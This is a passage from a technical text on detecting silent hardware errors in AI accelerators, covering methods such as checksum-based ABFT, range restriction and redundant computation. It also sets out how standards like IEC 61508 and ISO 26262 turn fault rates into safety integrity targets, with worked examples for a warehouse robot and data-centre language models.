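The extra row and column increase the number of multiplications for two n-by-n matrices by a fraction of about 2/n, or 0.05% when n is 4,096. Huang and Abraham compare their method with self-checking circuits, which needed 73% more hardware to detect single-bit errors, and with repeating the calculation, which doubles the time. In practice, summing the results and moving the data add more overhead than the extra multiplications. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) lists a GPU version called FT-GEMM that took 8.89% longer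 on average than Nvidia's library.

The check catches arithmetic errors as soon as the multiplication ends, whether the fault is transient or permanent. It can correct several errors if they all lie in one row, because each column's sum then shows how far off its one wrong value is. But four errors can cancel out. For example, adding 5 to 19 and 50 and subtracting 5 from 22 and 43 leaves every sum unchanged. This is unlikely to happen by chance. A more realistic danger is a control fault that cancels the whole calculation, including the checksums, and leaves zeros everywhere. The check then passes because the zeros add up to zero. It also misses a weight that was already wrong when the program calculated the sums.

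### How large a mismatch counts as an error

With whole numbers, the sums must match exactly. Floating-point sums rarely do, because the two calculations round at different points. BF16, for example, stores numbers between 512 and 1,024 in steps of 4, so it rounds a correct result of 701 to 700. The program therefore has to allow enough mismatch to avoid false alarms on healthy hardware, but not so much that it misses real errors.

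The classic tolerance for a checksum test is the number of products in each sum times the format's relative rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the result is about 0.0005 in FP32 but about 32 in BF16. This is why Ma and colleagues ran their checksum test on defective servers in FP32, after it had raised false alarms on healthy servers in BF16.

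Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the mismatches instead. He ran 20,000 fault-free BF16 multiplications on an Nvidia T4 GPU, which gave about 80 million row mismatches, and extrapolated from them a tolerance that should produce one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the finished results. With one flip per test, the check caught 78% of flips in the sign and 76% of flips in the exponent, missing the 90% target for the exponent that he had set before collecting any data. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits.

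His first analysis also had a bug that left infinite mismatches out of the alarm count, which understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. NaN causes a similar problem because comparing it with any tolerance gives "false". A program must test for both separately, or it may miss the most obvious errors.

Much of the difficulty comes from checking too late. Many accelerators add up BF16 products in FP32 and round only the final result. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, calculate that checking before this rounding reveals errors about 1,000 times smaller. They also set a separate tolerance for each row, using the fact that

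variance ≤ (largest value − mean) × (mean − smallest value)

so the program needs only three simple statistics. In BF16 the tolerance was still 48 to 158 times the real rounding mismatch, but the check caught every flip in the top five exponent bits and raised no false alarms. The version for Huawei's Ascend accelerators slowed multiplication by an average of 11.98%. Checking before rounding requires changes to the multiplication routine itself, which may be impossible for a team that depends on a vendor's closed library.

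Quantised models avoid the problem because integer arithmetic is exact. One method, TR-ABFT, keeps only the remainder of each sum after division by 239. A single bit flip changes a sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so the remainder always changes. TR-ABFT can therefore detect the error, but it can't correct it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a method, SProbe, that is meant to restore the exact value, and tests it on an H100.

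### Infinite values in attention

The usual correction fails when a value becomes infinite, because infinity divided by infinity is NaN, which doesn't show where the error is. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a checksum method for attention layers that handles infinity, NaN and numbers above about 10 billion. When the division fails, the program searches the row or column for the extreme value and rebuilds it from the others. In the example above, if 50 had become infinite, the program would calculate 93 − 43 = 50.

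ATTNChecker divides each attention layer into three sections and checks the result of each: the attention scores, the weighted values and the final output. The scores need their own check before softmax because checksums remain valid through multiplication and addition but not through softmax. Softmax can also spread errors. One extreme value in the keys corrupts a single column of scores before softmax, which the program can still repair, but can corrupt the whole table of scores afterwards. The method can correct one original error per section.

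Liang and colleagues injected extreme errors while fine-tuning four small language models. Without protection, a single infinity in the values always made the loss NaN. Their protection method, ATTNChecker, corrected every injected error and slowed training by an average of 7%. Correction added less than 10% to the time of a training step, while reloading a checkpoint and repeating the step added more than 200%. That comparison assumes a checkpoint after every step, so a real restart would usually lose far more work. A program can also skip a bad step, which takes less time than either.

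The perfect score applies only to the extreme errors that ATTNChecker was designed to detect. Xia and colleagues tested it against errors of all sizes across the whole model. With 10 wrong values per fault, the perplexity of their Llama model rose by 4.07, about as much as without protection. On a Qwen model, ATTNChecker also slowed training by 36.7%. The test puts ATTNChecker at a disadvantage because it protects only attention, and many of the faults struck other layers or the backward pass. But the results still show that ATTNChecker can't be relied on to protect a whole training run.

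### Value ranges

Checking only whether a value's size is normal takes less computation. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman introduced one such method, Ranger, in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2021). The developer first runs the model on ordinary data without faults and records the range of values in each layer. During operation, the program moves any value outside this range back to the nearest limit.

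Suppose the activations in one layer of the robot's model normally lie between 0 and 12. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, Ranger immediately replaces it with 12, without a second calculation. That value is still wrong, but the later layers can often tolerate an error of this size. In tests, Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient with almost no extra computing.

Range limits can't catch a wrong value that falls within them. With limits of 0 and 12, for example, the result stays in range if 0.5 becomes 1.0 or a thread reads the neighbouring weight. Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU faults produced mostly zeros and ordinary numbers, though many of those numbers may still have been outside a layer's normal range. The limits can also distort a correct value if the robot's camera captures something unlike the images used to set them.

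Language models are harder to protect this way because a few of their activations are normally hundreds of times larger than the rest. A fixed limit has to allow for them and so lets large errors in the other values pass. A limit that depends on the current input can be tighter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that

|x · w| ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖w‖

where x · w is one output of a layer and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. No correct result can exceed this bound, apart from rounding. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) injected between 1 and 256 bit flips into five language models. In the linear layers of the four ordinary ones, a check based on the inequality detected about as many faults as V-ABFT and cost substantially less.

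The bound is still loose. If the activations and weights are unrelated, a typical output is smaller than the bound by a factor of √n, or 64 for 4,096 activations, so an output could be dozens of times too large and still pass. The two methods probably have similar detection rates because many injected flips cause enormous errors, which both find easily.

Tightening such a limit catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. When Xia and colleagues set the alarm threshold in their growth check on the Llama model as low as they could, the check caught all 96 test faults but raised false alarms in 16.5% of fault-free steps. At the setting they chose, it raised no false alarms in 200 steps but caught only 35% of the faults with 10 wrong values and 85% of those with 100,000.

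### Doing the whole calculation again

Repeating the calculation and comparing the results requires no assumption about what an error looks like, so it can reveal small errors, errors that look plausible and skipped work, as long as the two runs don't go wrong in the same way.

Running a calculation twice on the same hardware and comparing the results can miss a permanent fault. If the lowest output bit of a multiplier is stuck at 1, it computes 3 × 4 as 13 both times, and the program accepts the matching results. A particle strike would almost certainly corrupt only one of the two runs, so the results would differ.

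One remedy is to vary the second calculation. The program can double one input, multiply, and halve the result by shifting its bits one place to the right. The faulty multiplier computes 6 × 4 as 25 instead of 24, and the shift drops the last bit, giving 12. This differs from the 13 in the first run and exposes the fault. Huang and Abraham list this method, called recomputing with shifted operands, among the older techniques.

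Running the calculation on a second chip is the more general solution.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Extra cost | When it detects an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs on one chip | Transient errors and most intermittent ones | Errors that the chip repeats exactly | About 100% more computing | After the second run |
| One run on each of two chips | Random faults in either chip, including permanent ones | Errors that both chips make | A second chip | When both have finished |
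| Lockstep | The same, and very early | Errors that both processors make | A second processor and a comparison circuit | Within a few clock cycles |
| Majority vote among three chips | The same, and the system can carry on | Two chips that make the same error, or a faulty voter | Two more chips | At the vote |

None of these methods catches a frozen camera image or a wrong weight that every run uses. Two chips of the same type also share any design mistake.

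Lockstep processors run the same instructions, and a circuit continually compares their outputs. Designers often run the second processor a few clock cycles behind the first, so that a brief voltage dip hits them at different points in the program. Lockstep is common in small controllers for cars and machines but rare in large AI accelerators. In a robot, it therefore usually protects the controller that supervises the accelerator, and the accelerator needs other checks.

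With two results, the system knows that one is wrong but not which. Three allow a majority vote. If each chip gives a wrong result with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3q² − 2q³

If each chip's failure probability q is 0.1%, the three-chip system's is about 0.0003%, over 300 times lower. But if 2% of each chip's failures come from a cause that hits all three, such as a shared power supply, those failures add 0.002%, nearly seven times the 0.0003%. Separate power supplies would then help more than a fourth chip.

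Comparing results from GPUs also requires either a fixed order of additions, as in deterministic training, or a tolerance for small differences. The robot can avoid this by voting on the final command instead of the tensors, although small differences might still cause two healthy chips to produce different commands when a detection is borderline.

#### SpareTrain

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to reduce the overhead of duplicating all calculations in a large training run. Like AEGIS, it uses the recomputation of discarded activations as the second run of those calculations. It postpones most of the other repetitions until the GPU would be idle, for instance while it waits for data from other GPUs. The postponed work takes up memory, so when memory runs short, SpareTrain repeats the shortest operations immediately.

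The team trained three large models, including Llama-3-70B, on up to 32 H200 GPUs. SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14% compared with no protection and was 12% to 35% faster than simple duplication. In one test, the unprotected program processed 122 tokens per second, SpareTrain 113 and simple duplication 92. Even simple duplication did not halve the speed, because a GPU spends part of each step waiting.

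Park and colleagues describe the result as complete detection of silent errors, which is true of transient errors in the duplicated operations. But as with AEGIS, a defect that repeats the same wrong answer would go undetected. AEGIS slowed training less, but it used sums to check many of the operations that SpareTrain repeats in full, and sums can miss small errors.

#### Repeating only the sensitive parts

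*Selective duplication* repeats only the operations in which errors do the most harm. TrainSDC repeats the computation of the queries and keys. Another candidate is the fragile down-projection in the last block of Phi-3.5-mini. It accounts for less than 1% of the model's arithmetic, so repeating it adds little computation.

The benefit can also be small, because a small layer suffers few faults. Suppose a layer receives 1% of all errors, and 7% of those cause harm, compared with 1% of errors in the rest of the model. The layer then accounts for 0.07 of every 1.06 harmful errors, so protecting it perfectly would remove about 7% of them. That is worthwhile for 1% more computing, but most harmful errors would remain.

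In a mixture-of-experts model, running the router's calculation twice doesn't detect a flipped bit in its weights, because both runs use the same corrupted weight. The program can instead keep a second copy of the router's weights and compare the two. The router is so small that the copy takes up almost no memory.

### What to do after an alarm

A detector only raises an alarm. The designer chooses the response separately, but it has to suit the detector's false alarm rate. At one false alarm per million multiplications, a robot that performs 500 multiplications a second would get a false alarm about every 33 minutes. Nobody would notice if the robot repeated one multiplication that often, but stopping it every 33 minutes would be far too disruptive.

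Repeating the operation is the obvious first response, because it fixes transient errors and takes little time. The robot normally responds in 80 milliseconds and has a deadline of 100, which leaves enough time to repeat a layer but probably not the whole model. The program should also count its retries, since a chip that needs them repeatedly is probably defective.

If the error returns, the work has to move to another device. A data centre can send a user's request to another server within seconds. Moving part of a training run is harder because the GPUs work in step. *MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) lets another machine in the cluster take over a failed machine's share of the training, so the run can continue without a spare. Operators who prefer spares must decide how many to keep and where. Quirk and colleagues at Meta developed formulas for this decision that compare GPU block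 sizes and the numbers of spare blocks and spare trays.

**Restore a checkpoint.** Saving often wastes time on saving, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A formula that John Young published in 1974 balances the two:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

Llama 3's training stopped unexpectedly about every 186 minutes. If training paused for one minute to save each checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints would be about 19 minutes, and saving and repeated work would together take about 10% of the time. If the run stopped every 28 minutes, the best interval would be 7.5 minutes, and saving and repeated work would take about 27% of the time. Very large clusters therefore need faster saving or a way to survive failures without restarting. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with redundant work and reports a 40% to 50% gain in training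 time over checkpoints alone or full copies, but only in simulations of 600,000 H100s.

The formula assumes that the operator notices a failure immediately. Because of silent errors, operators also need to keep older checkpoints.

A system can keep running with degraded service. For example, a robot might slow down from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second while it tests its AI accelerator. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it falls from 75 cm to about 8 cm. Even if the accelerator then hangs and braking starts only after 380 milliseconds, the robot stops within 27 cm, compared with 1.32 metres at the higher speed. A language model service can accept fewer requests, or pass them to a smaller model and tell the users.

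The last resort is to enter a **safe state**, in which the system stops producing results. The robot brakes, and a language model returns an error message instead of an answer.

### Choices for two systems

An embedded perception system, such as the robot's, has milliseconds to react and little spare hardware, but its model is small and rarely changes. A language model in a data centre has more time and many spare machines, but checking everything would take a lot of extra computation. The combinations below are reasonable starting points that an engineer would adjust after fault-injection tests.

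| Decision | Embedded perception system | Language model in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | ECC, and a checksum of all weights before each image | ECC and scrubbing, and a checksum whenever a server loads the weights |
| Arithmetic | Exact integer checksums, if the model is quantised | Checksums before rounding, at least for a sample of multiplications |
| Value ranges | Fixed limits for each layer | Tests for infinity and NaN, and limits that depend on the input |
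| Whole computation | Lockstep for the supervising controller, and a second accelerator if the risk justifies it | Repeated samples of requests on a second server; recomputation during training |
| Errors likely to remain | Plausible wrong values from a single accelerator | Small errors in operations outside the sample |
| First response | Repeat the layer if time allows | Repeat the operation or the request |
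| If the error returns | Slow down, and switch accelerators if there are two | Remove the GPU and use a spare |
| Last resort | Brake | Return an error message, or restore an older checkpoint in training |
| Time available | Tens of milliseconds | Seconds for a request, minutes for a training run |

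## Judging whether the hardware is reliable enough

Error checks always miss some faults, so someone has to decide how many missed faults are acceptable. For a machine that can hurt people, an assessor works through five steps:

1. Identify the hazard, such as a robot driving into a person, and the state in which the machine is safe.
2. Give the function that prevents the hazard an integrity level, which limits how often it may fail.
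3. Divide that limit among the components.
4. Analyse how each component can fail and what happens then.
5. Check the evidence for every number and assumption.

In many industries the result is a *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is tolerable. No standard can define "tolerable" for every use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use.

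### From a hazard to an integrity level

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in all industries. It defines a *safety function* as one that keeps a machine in a safe state, or returns it to one, when a specific hazard arises. For example, a robot's safety function might be to stop before hitting a person, and recognising people is part of that function only if the robot relies on it to stop. The integrity level therefore applies to the function, and a chip needs to be only as reliable as its role in that function requires.

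The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For a function that acts continuously or often, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the standard instead limits the probability that it fails when needed. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4.

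ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and uses its own levels, ASIL A to D. The assessor scores each hazard on its severity (up to 3), how often the dangerous situation occurs (exposure, up to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7.

If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city, the injury could be fatal and nobody in the car can intervene. Cars often encounter pedestrians in cities, so the hazard could score 10 and need ASIL D. With an attentive driver, the controllability score might fall from 3 to 2, which would lower the level to ASIL C. Removing the driver can therefore make the hardware requirement stricter even if the chip and model stay the same.

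The warehouse robot's assessor would use IEC 61508 or one of the machinery standards that build on it, because the robot is not a road vehicle. There is no official conversion between SIL and ASIL.

### Dividing the limit among the components

ISO 26262's target for ASIL D is fewer than 10 FIT of hardware failures that defeat the safety function, counted across all the hardware behind that function. If the camera contributes 2 FIT, the brake controller 2 FIT, and the wiring and power supply 1 FIT, an accelerator with 4 FIT brings the total to 9, which meets the target. An accelerator with 5 FIT would bring the total to 10 and miss the target, even though 5 FIT is only half the limit.

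ISO 26262 also allows *decomposition*, in which two independent elements share a requirement. For example, two elements developed to ASIL B can together fulfil an ASIL D requirement if no single cause can defeat both. Decomposition relaxes the rules for developing each element, but the numerical targets for random hardware failures still apply to the two elements together. An assessor should therefore not accept it as a reason for leaving faults out of the calculation.

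Two kinds of analysis supply the numbers. A *failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis* (FMEDA) lists how each part can fail, how often, what the failure does and which check would detect it. A *fault tree* starts from the hazard and works back to combinations of causes. For example, the robot fails to brake if the accelerator gives a wrong result and the checks miss it, or if the camera freezes and the freeze check misses it. The analyst adds the rates of alternative causes. If causes must occur together, their probabilities are multiplied, which is correct only if the causes are independent.

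### Three measures for random faults

The *single-point fault metric* (SPFM) shows how well the design copes with faults that can defeat the safety function without any other fault:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of such faults that no check controls) / (total fault rate)

The total covers all faults in the safety-related hardware, including harmless ones.

A *latent fault* does no harm at first but leaves the system unprotected against another fault. A broken comparison circuit is an example, because the robot works normally until the accelerator makes a mistake. The *latent fault metric* (LFM) is

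LFM = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (total fault rate − rate of uncontrolled single-point faults)

Both metrics are percentages, so neither limits the absolute number of failures. The *probabilistic metric for random hardware failures* (PMHF) does that. It is the average rate at which random hardware failures defeat the safety function over the vehicle's service life. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of online notes, gives it as the sum of the uncontrolled single-point faults and the combinations of a latent fault with a second fault. According to Infineon, ISO 26262 also accepts an alternative that rates each cause of failure separately.

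| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Hardware failure rate (PMHF) | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The failure-rate targets are required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for ASIL B, as In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* explains.

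### One chip, two levels of detection

Suppose an accelerator has a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT and half of its faults are harmless. Its checks detect either 99% or 90% of the remaining 500 FIT.

| | 99% detected | 90% detected | ASIL D target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fault rate | 1,000 FIT | 1,000 FIT | none |
| Potentially dangerous | 500 FIT | 500 FIT | none |
| Dangerous and undetected | 5 FIT | 50 FIT | below 10 FIT |
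| Single-point fault metric | 99.5% | 95% | at least 99% |

The chip meets both targets with 99% detection. With 90%, it misses both, as well as the 97% for ASIL C, but still satisfies ASIL B. A chip can also meet one target and miss the other. One with 10,000 FIT and the same 99.5% would leave 50 FIT, well above the 10 FIT target, while one with 8 FIT and no checks could meet that target but miss the percentage.

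Latent faults require a separate calculation. Suppose 150 of the 500 FIT of harmless faults are undetected faults in the checking circuits. The latent fault metric is then 1 − 150/995, or about 85%, which is too low for ASIL D. A start-up self-test that finds 60% of these faults leaves 60 FIT latent and raises the metric to 94%.

These latent faults add very little to the failure rate. If each of them disabled every check, the rate at which a second, dangerous fault follows would average about

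½ × (60 × 10⁻⁹) × (495 × 10⁻⁹) × 10,000 hours = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or 0.15 FIT over a service life of 10,000 hours. The latent fault metric therefore imposes a discipline that the failure rate alone would not.

#### Transient faults can hide permanent ones

ISO 26262 lets engineers treat transient faults separately from permanent ones, either by giving them their own single-point fault target or by arguing that the checks control them. Combining the two kinds can be misleading, for example, if 900 of a chip's 1,000 FIT are transient faults, mostly particle strikes in memory with ECC, and the other 100 are permanent faults.

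| | Transient | Permanent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fault rate | 900 FIT | 100 FIT | 1,000 FIT |
| Dangerous and undetected | 1 FIT | 4 FIT | 5 FIT |
| Single-point fault metric | 99.9% | 96% | 99.5% |

The combined figure is still 99.5%, but the figure for permanent faults is below the 99% target. ECC raises the combined figure enough to mask weak tests of the arithmetic circuits. This matters especially for AI accelerators, because designers can protect their large memories with little overhead but not their large arithmetic arrays.

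#### What counts as harmless or detected

IEC 61508 uses a similar percentage, the *safe failure fraction*, but since 2010 it has excluded failures that have no effect on the safety function. If none of the 500 FIT of harmless faults affects the safety function, the fraction is 495/500, or 99%, instead of 99.5%. Error masking by the model therefore raises the percentage under ISO 26262 but not the safe failure fraction.

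A check counts towards the 99% only if it acts before the hazard becomes unavoidable. Testing the robot with stored images while it charges helps find latent faults in a spare accelerator, but it can't prevent a collision seconds after a fault occurs. An assessor should ask how soon after a fault each check acts, as well as what share of faults it finds.

The 99% figure also needs evidence. Injecting about 300 random dangerous faults and detecting all of them would support it at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of fault injected. The raw rate needs checking too, because a rate from a reliability handbook may leave out test escapes. If the raw rate is ten times too low, accurate percentages won't correct it.

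### What the AI standards add

The calculation above would be the same for a conventional chip, but AI makes it harder to decide which wrong results are dangerous, and the older standards give little help with that. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, notes that mature functional-safety standards don't cover AI and some explicitly forbid it. It explains that these standards first dealt mainly with random hardware failures, then turned to design mistakes as software took over safety functions. Engineers normally avoid such mistakes by writing a detailed specification and testing against it, but this only partly works for a trained model because its behaviour comes from data.

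TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, extra measures can make up for the gaps in the second, and the third has gaps that no known measures can close. The report also classifies AI by how the system uses it, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on safety. The reliability required of the same accelerator can therefore differ greatly between two robots. TR 5469 has sections on AI hardware and on vulnerability to random hardware failures, but as a technical report it offers only guidance, with no requirements for a product to meet.

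ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's shortcomings, by systematic errors and by random hardware errors in AI elements. UL Solutions, a certification company, describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. The hardware metrics of ISO 26262 still apply.

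Dividing the work this way can leave an assumption untested. The British standards body BSI published a worked example of PAS 8800 for a model that recognises traffic signs. It covers the model's shortcomings and assumes that random hardware failures are handled elsewhere. That limit is sensible for an example, but in a real project the hardware team may assume that the model tolerates half of all faults, while the model team assumes that the hardware delivers correct numbers. Nobody has then tested the 50% figure used in the calculation, so an assessor should ask which team is responsible for it.

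Successors to both documents are under way. ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan to revise it as a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for a full international standard. The first two are *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms, and *Part 2*, which will contain general requirements. Registration is an early stage, so manufacturers will probably have to work with PAS 8800 for some time.

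A stricter companion to TR 5469, TS 22440, is due. According to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Both sets of requirements are meant to be used alongside the existing standards. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

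### Reading a chip's safety claim

Chip makers often advertise an ASIL, but the details of the rating matter more than the letter. In 2020, Nvidia announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had assessed its Xavier driving processor at ASIL C for random hardware integrity and ASIL D for systematic capability. Nvidia has since released faster driving processors, but this claim is useful practice because it gives the two levels separately.

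*Random hardware integrity* concerns faults that strike individual chips. ASIL C corresponds to a single-point metric of at least 97% and a failure rate below 100 FIT, so this rating is not enough by itself for an ASIL D function. The car maker would need additional measures outside the chip, such as a second processor that checks the first. *Systematic capability* concerns mistakes in design and development. ASIL D here means that the developer followed the strictest rules for avoiding such mistakes. The rating does not measure how often a particle strike corrupts a result, which a buyer who reads only "ASIL D" could easily miss.

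Neither level describes the car, because a chip maker usually doesn't know which car will use the chip. It assumes a purpose, a temperature range and a set of external checks, and lists these assumptions in a safety manual. A claimed level holds only if the car maker meets them. The calculated failure rate also depends on settings. In a Texas Instruments calculation tool, it changes with which parts of the chip the user marks as safety-related and which diagnostics they select. If the car maker switches off a diagnostic to save time, the advertised figure no longer applies.

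An assessor should also find out which parts of the chip the claim covers. Many driving chips contain a small group of lockstep processors for safety tasks and a much larger AI accelerator. A strict safety level for the lockstep processors does not apply to the accelerator, which does the model's arithmetic.

A chip with no faults can still run a model that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. The chip's safety claim doesn't cover the model's mistakes or weights that a fault damaged during training, so the assessor also needs tests of the final model.

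### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Safety standards are mostly voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them, but the EU AI Act is binding. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the systems or their environment. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this.

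Hardware faults fit this wording, but the article gives no failure rate, diagnostic coverage or integrity level. A developer could use an analysis under IEC 61508 as evidence of resilience. The analysis would not establish accuracy, because it doesn't show how often the model is wrong on fault-free hardware.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

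Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because they fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules. For the warehouse robot, the assessor has to check which requirements come from the amended Act and which from the EU's machinery rules, and whether the vision model counts as a safety component.

### Does AI need hardware as reliable as conventional systems?

Steimers and Schneider rank hardware in classes that follow IEC 61508. The top four classes are for hardware with quantified reliability suitable for safety integrity levels (SIL) 4 down to 1. The next class is for hardware that lacks reliability figures but has a good record in the field, and the lowest is for newly released hardware. A new data-centre GPU would start in the lowest class, regardless of its speed, unless its maker published a failure analysis.

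The standards support one version of the claim. The hazard determines the integrity level, so replacing a conventional controller with an AI model does not raise the failure rate allowed for the safety function. But the rate of dangerous, undetected failures is what matters, and one chip can have many more faults than another without having more of these. Suppose a conventional controller has 100 FIT of faults, half of them harmless, and detects 98% of the rest. That leaves 1 FIT of dangerous, undetected failures. An accelerator with 1,000 FIT and the same harmless share would be just as reliable for this purpose if it detected 99.8% of the rest.

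This example also shows that if AI's greater volume of arithmetic and data requires more circuits, its checks have to be better to reach the same result.

#### How much credit should masking get?

One objection to demanding equal reliability is that models mask most random errors. In principle, the calculation already accounts for this through the harmless share. If a model masked 99.7% of wrong values, an engineer might conclude that only 3 of the accelerator's 1,000 FIT were dangerous and that the accelerator needed no checks.

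That conclusion confuses errors with faults. The 99.7% is the right figure for a transient fault that produces a single wrong value, but a permanent fault that repeats in every frame will probably cause a wrong decision before long. With 900 FIT of transient faults and 100 FIT of permanent ones, the dangerous rate is then closer to

900 × 0.3% + 100 = 103 FIT

than to 3. The estimate for permanent faults is pessimistic, because some of them affect circuits or inputs that the model never uses. An engineer can earn credit for those by injecting permanent faults and watching complete sequences of frames.

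Steimers and Schneider's caution about masking is therefore well founded, but it doesn't rule out counting masking in the safety argument. Without masking, the original example, with 1,000 FIT and 99% detection, leaves 10 FIT instead of 5 and narrowly misses the ASIL D target. Slightly better detection would meet the target without relying on masking, so the argument would no longer depend on the model. That could be worth the expense if the developer plans to update the model every few months.

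#### Do the model's own mistakes matter more?

A more serious objection is that models make far more mistakes than hardware does. Suppose a vision model on sound hardware misses a person in one frame out of 10,000. At 30 frames a second, it processes 108,000 frames an hour, so it makes

108,000 / 10,000 = 10.8 mistakes an hour

That is about 11 billion FIT, while the hardware limit is 10 FIT. Reducing the hardware's share from 50 FIT to 5 seems pointless by comparison.

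But the robot doesn't have to act on every frame separately. Suppose it loses track of a person only after missing them in three frames in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen at a rate of about

108,000 × (1/10,000)³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or 108 FIT, and requiring four frames would reduce it to about 0.01 FIT. A hardware fault that corrupts every frame passes through the same filter unchanged. After filtering, a persistent fault with a rate of 50 FIT could be the largest remaining risk, even though it was invisible among the model's mistakes before.

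Real misses are rarely independent, because a person in dark clothes against a dark shelf looks much the same in the next frame. If each miss has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the model will still miss someone in three frames in a row about 2.7 times an hour, and its mistakes will again far outnumber the hardware's. So whether the model makes more mistakes than the hardware depends on how its misses cluster in time, which average accuracy doesn't measure. The comparison should count only mistakes that last long enough to cause harm, measured on continuous video.

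If the model's mistakes cause most failures, money spent on better hardware would be better spent on the model, but that doesn't make poor hardware acceptable for a safety function. A function that fails 2.7 times an hour fails far too often to meet any integrity level, even without hardware faults. It needs either a much better model or protection that doesn't depend on the model, which may also lower the reliability required of the AI's hardware.

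### When a simple monitor can take over

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, present three ways to build a safe system around an AI component, from a draft of TR 5469:

- A *backup* without AI takes over when a detector finds that the situation has become unsafe. It may perform worse than the AI or simply stop the machine.
- A *supervisor* keeps the AI's actions within limits that the designer knows to be safe.
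- *Redundant* AI components vote on the result or combine their outputs. This is the remaining choice if the designer has neither a safe backup nor safe limits.

A backup system would suit the warehouse robot. A laser scanner with its own simple controller can monitor the area in front of the robot and cut the motor power when anything enters it. The controller only compares distances with a boundary, so it needs no neural network. The AI still chooses routes and slows the robot smoothly for people, and the scanner cuts the power only if the AI fails to slow the robot.

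If the AI and the monitor fail independently, the rate of accidents is at most

rate of dangerous AI failures × probability that the monitor is broken when needed

Suppose the AI fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, or 100,000 FIT, counting both model mistakes and hardware faults. The monitor suffers undetected dangerous faults at 1,000 FIT, and staff test it every 200 hours. A fault lasts for 100 hours on average before the next test, so the monitor is broken about 0.01% of the time:

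1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 10⁻⁴

The accident rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would average one accident every 25 years. The AI's hardware can fail far more often than the safety function is allowed to, because the monitor catches almost all of the AI's failures. Those failures would still cause about 400 emergency stops a year across the fleet. If the AI failed much more often than once a year per robot, IEC 61508 would require a stricter calculation for the monitor.

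The monitor must detect the hazard without relying on the AI, act in time, and bring the system to a safe state even if the accelerator has hung. It must also be testable, and the AI must not be able to switch it off or override it.

#### Shared parts

This calculation assumes that the monitor fails independently of the AI. If only 1% of the AI's dangerous failures also disable the monitor, the accident rate rises from 10 FIT to about 1,000 FIT, or four accidents a year in the same fleet. Making the monitor's electronics ten times more reliable would barely change that rate.

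A *shared power supply* is the obvious example. A voltage dip can corrupt the accelerator's output and reset the monitor at the same moment.

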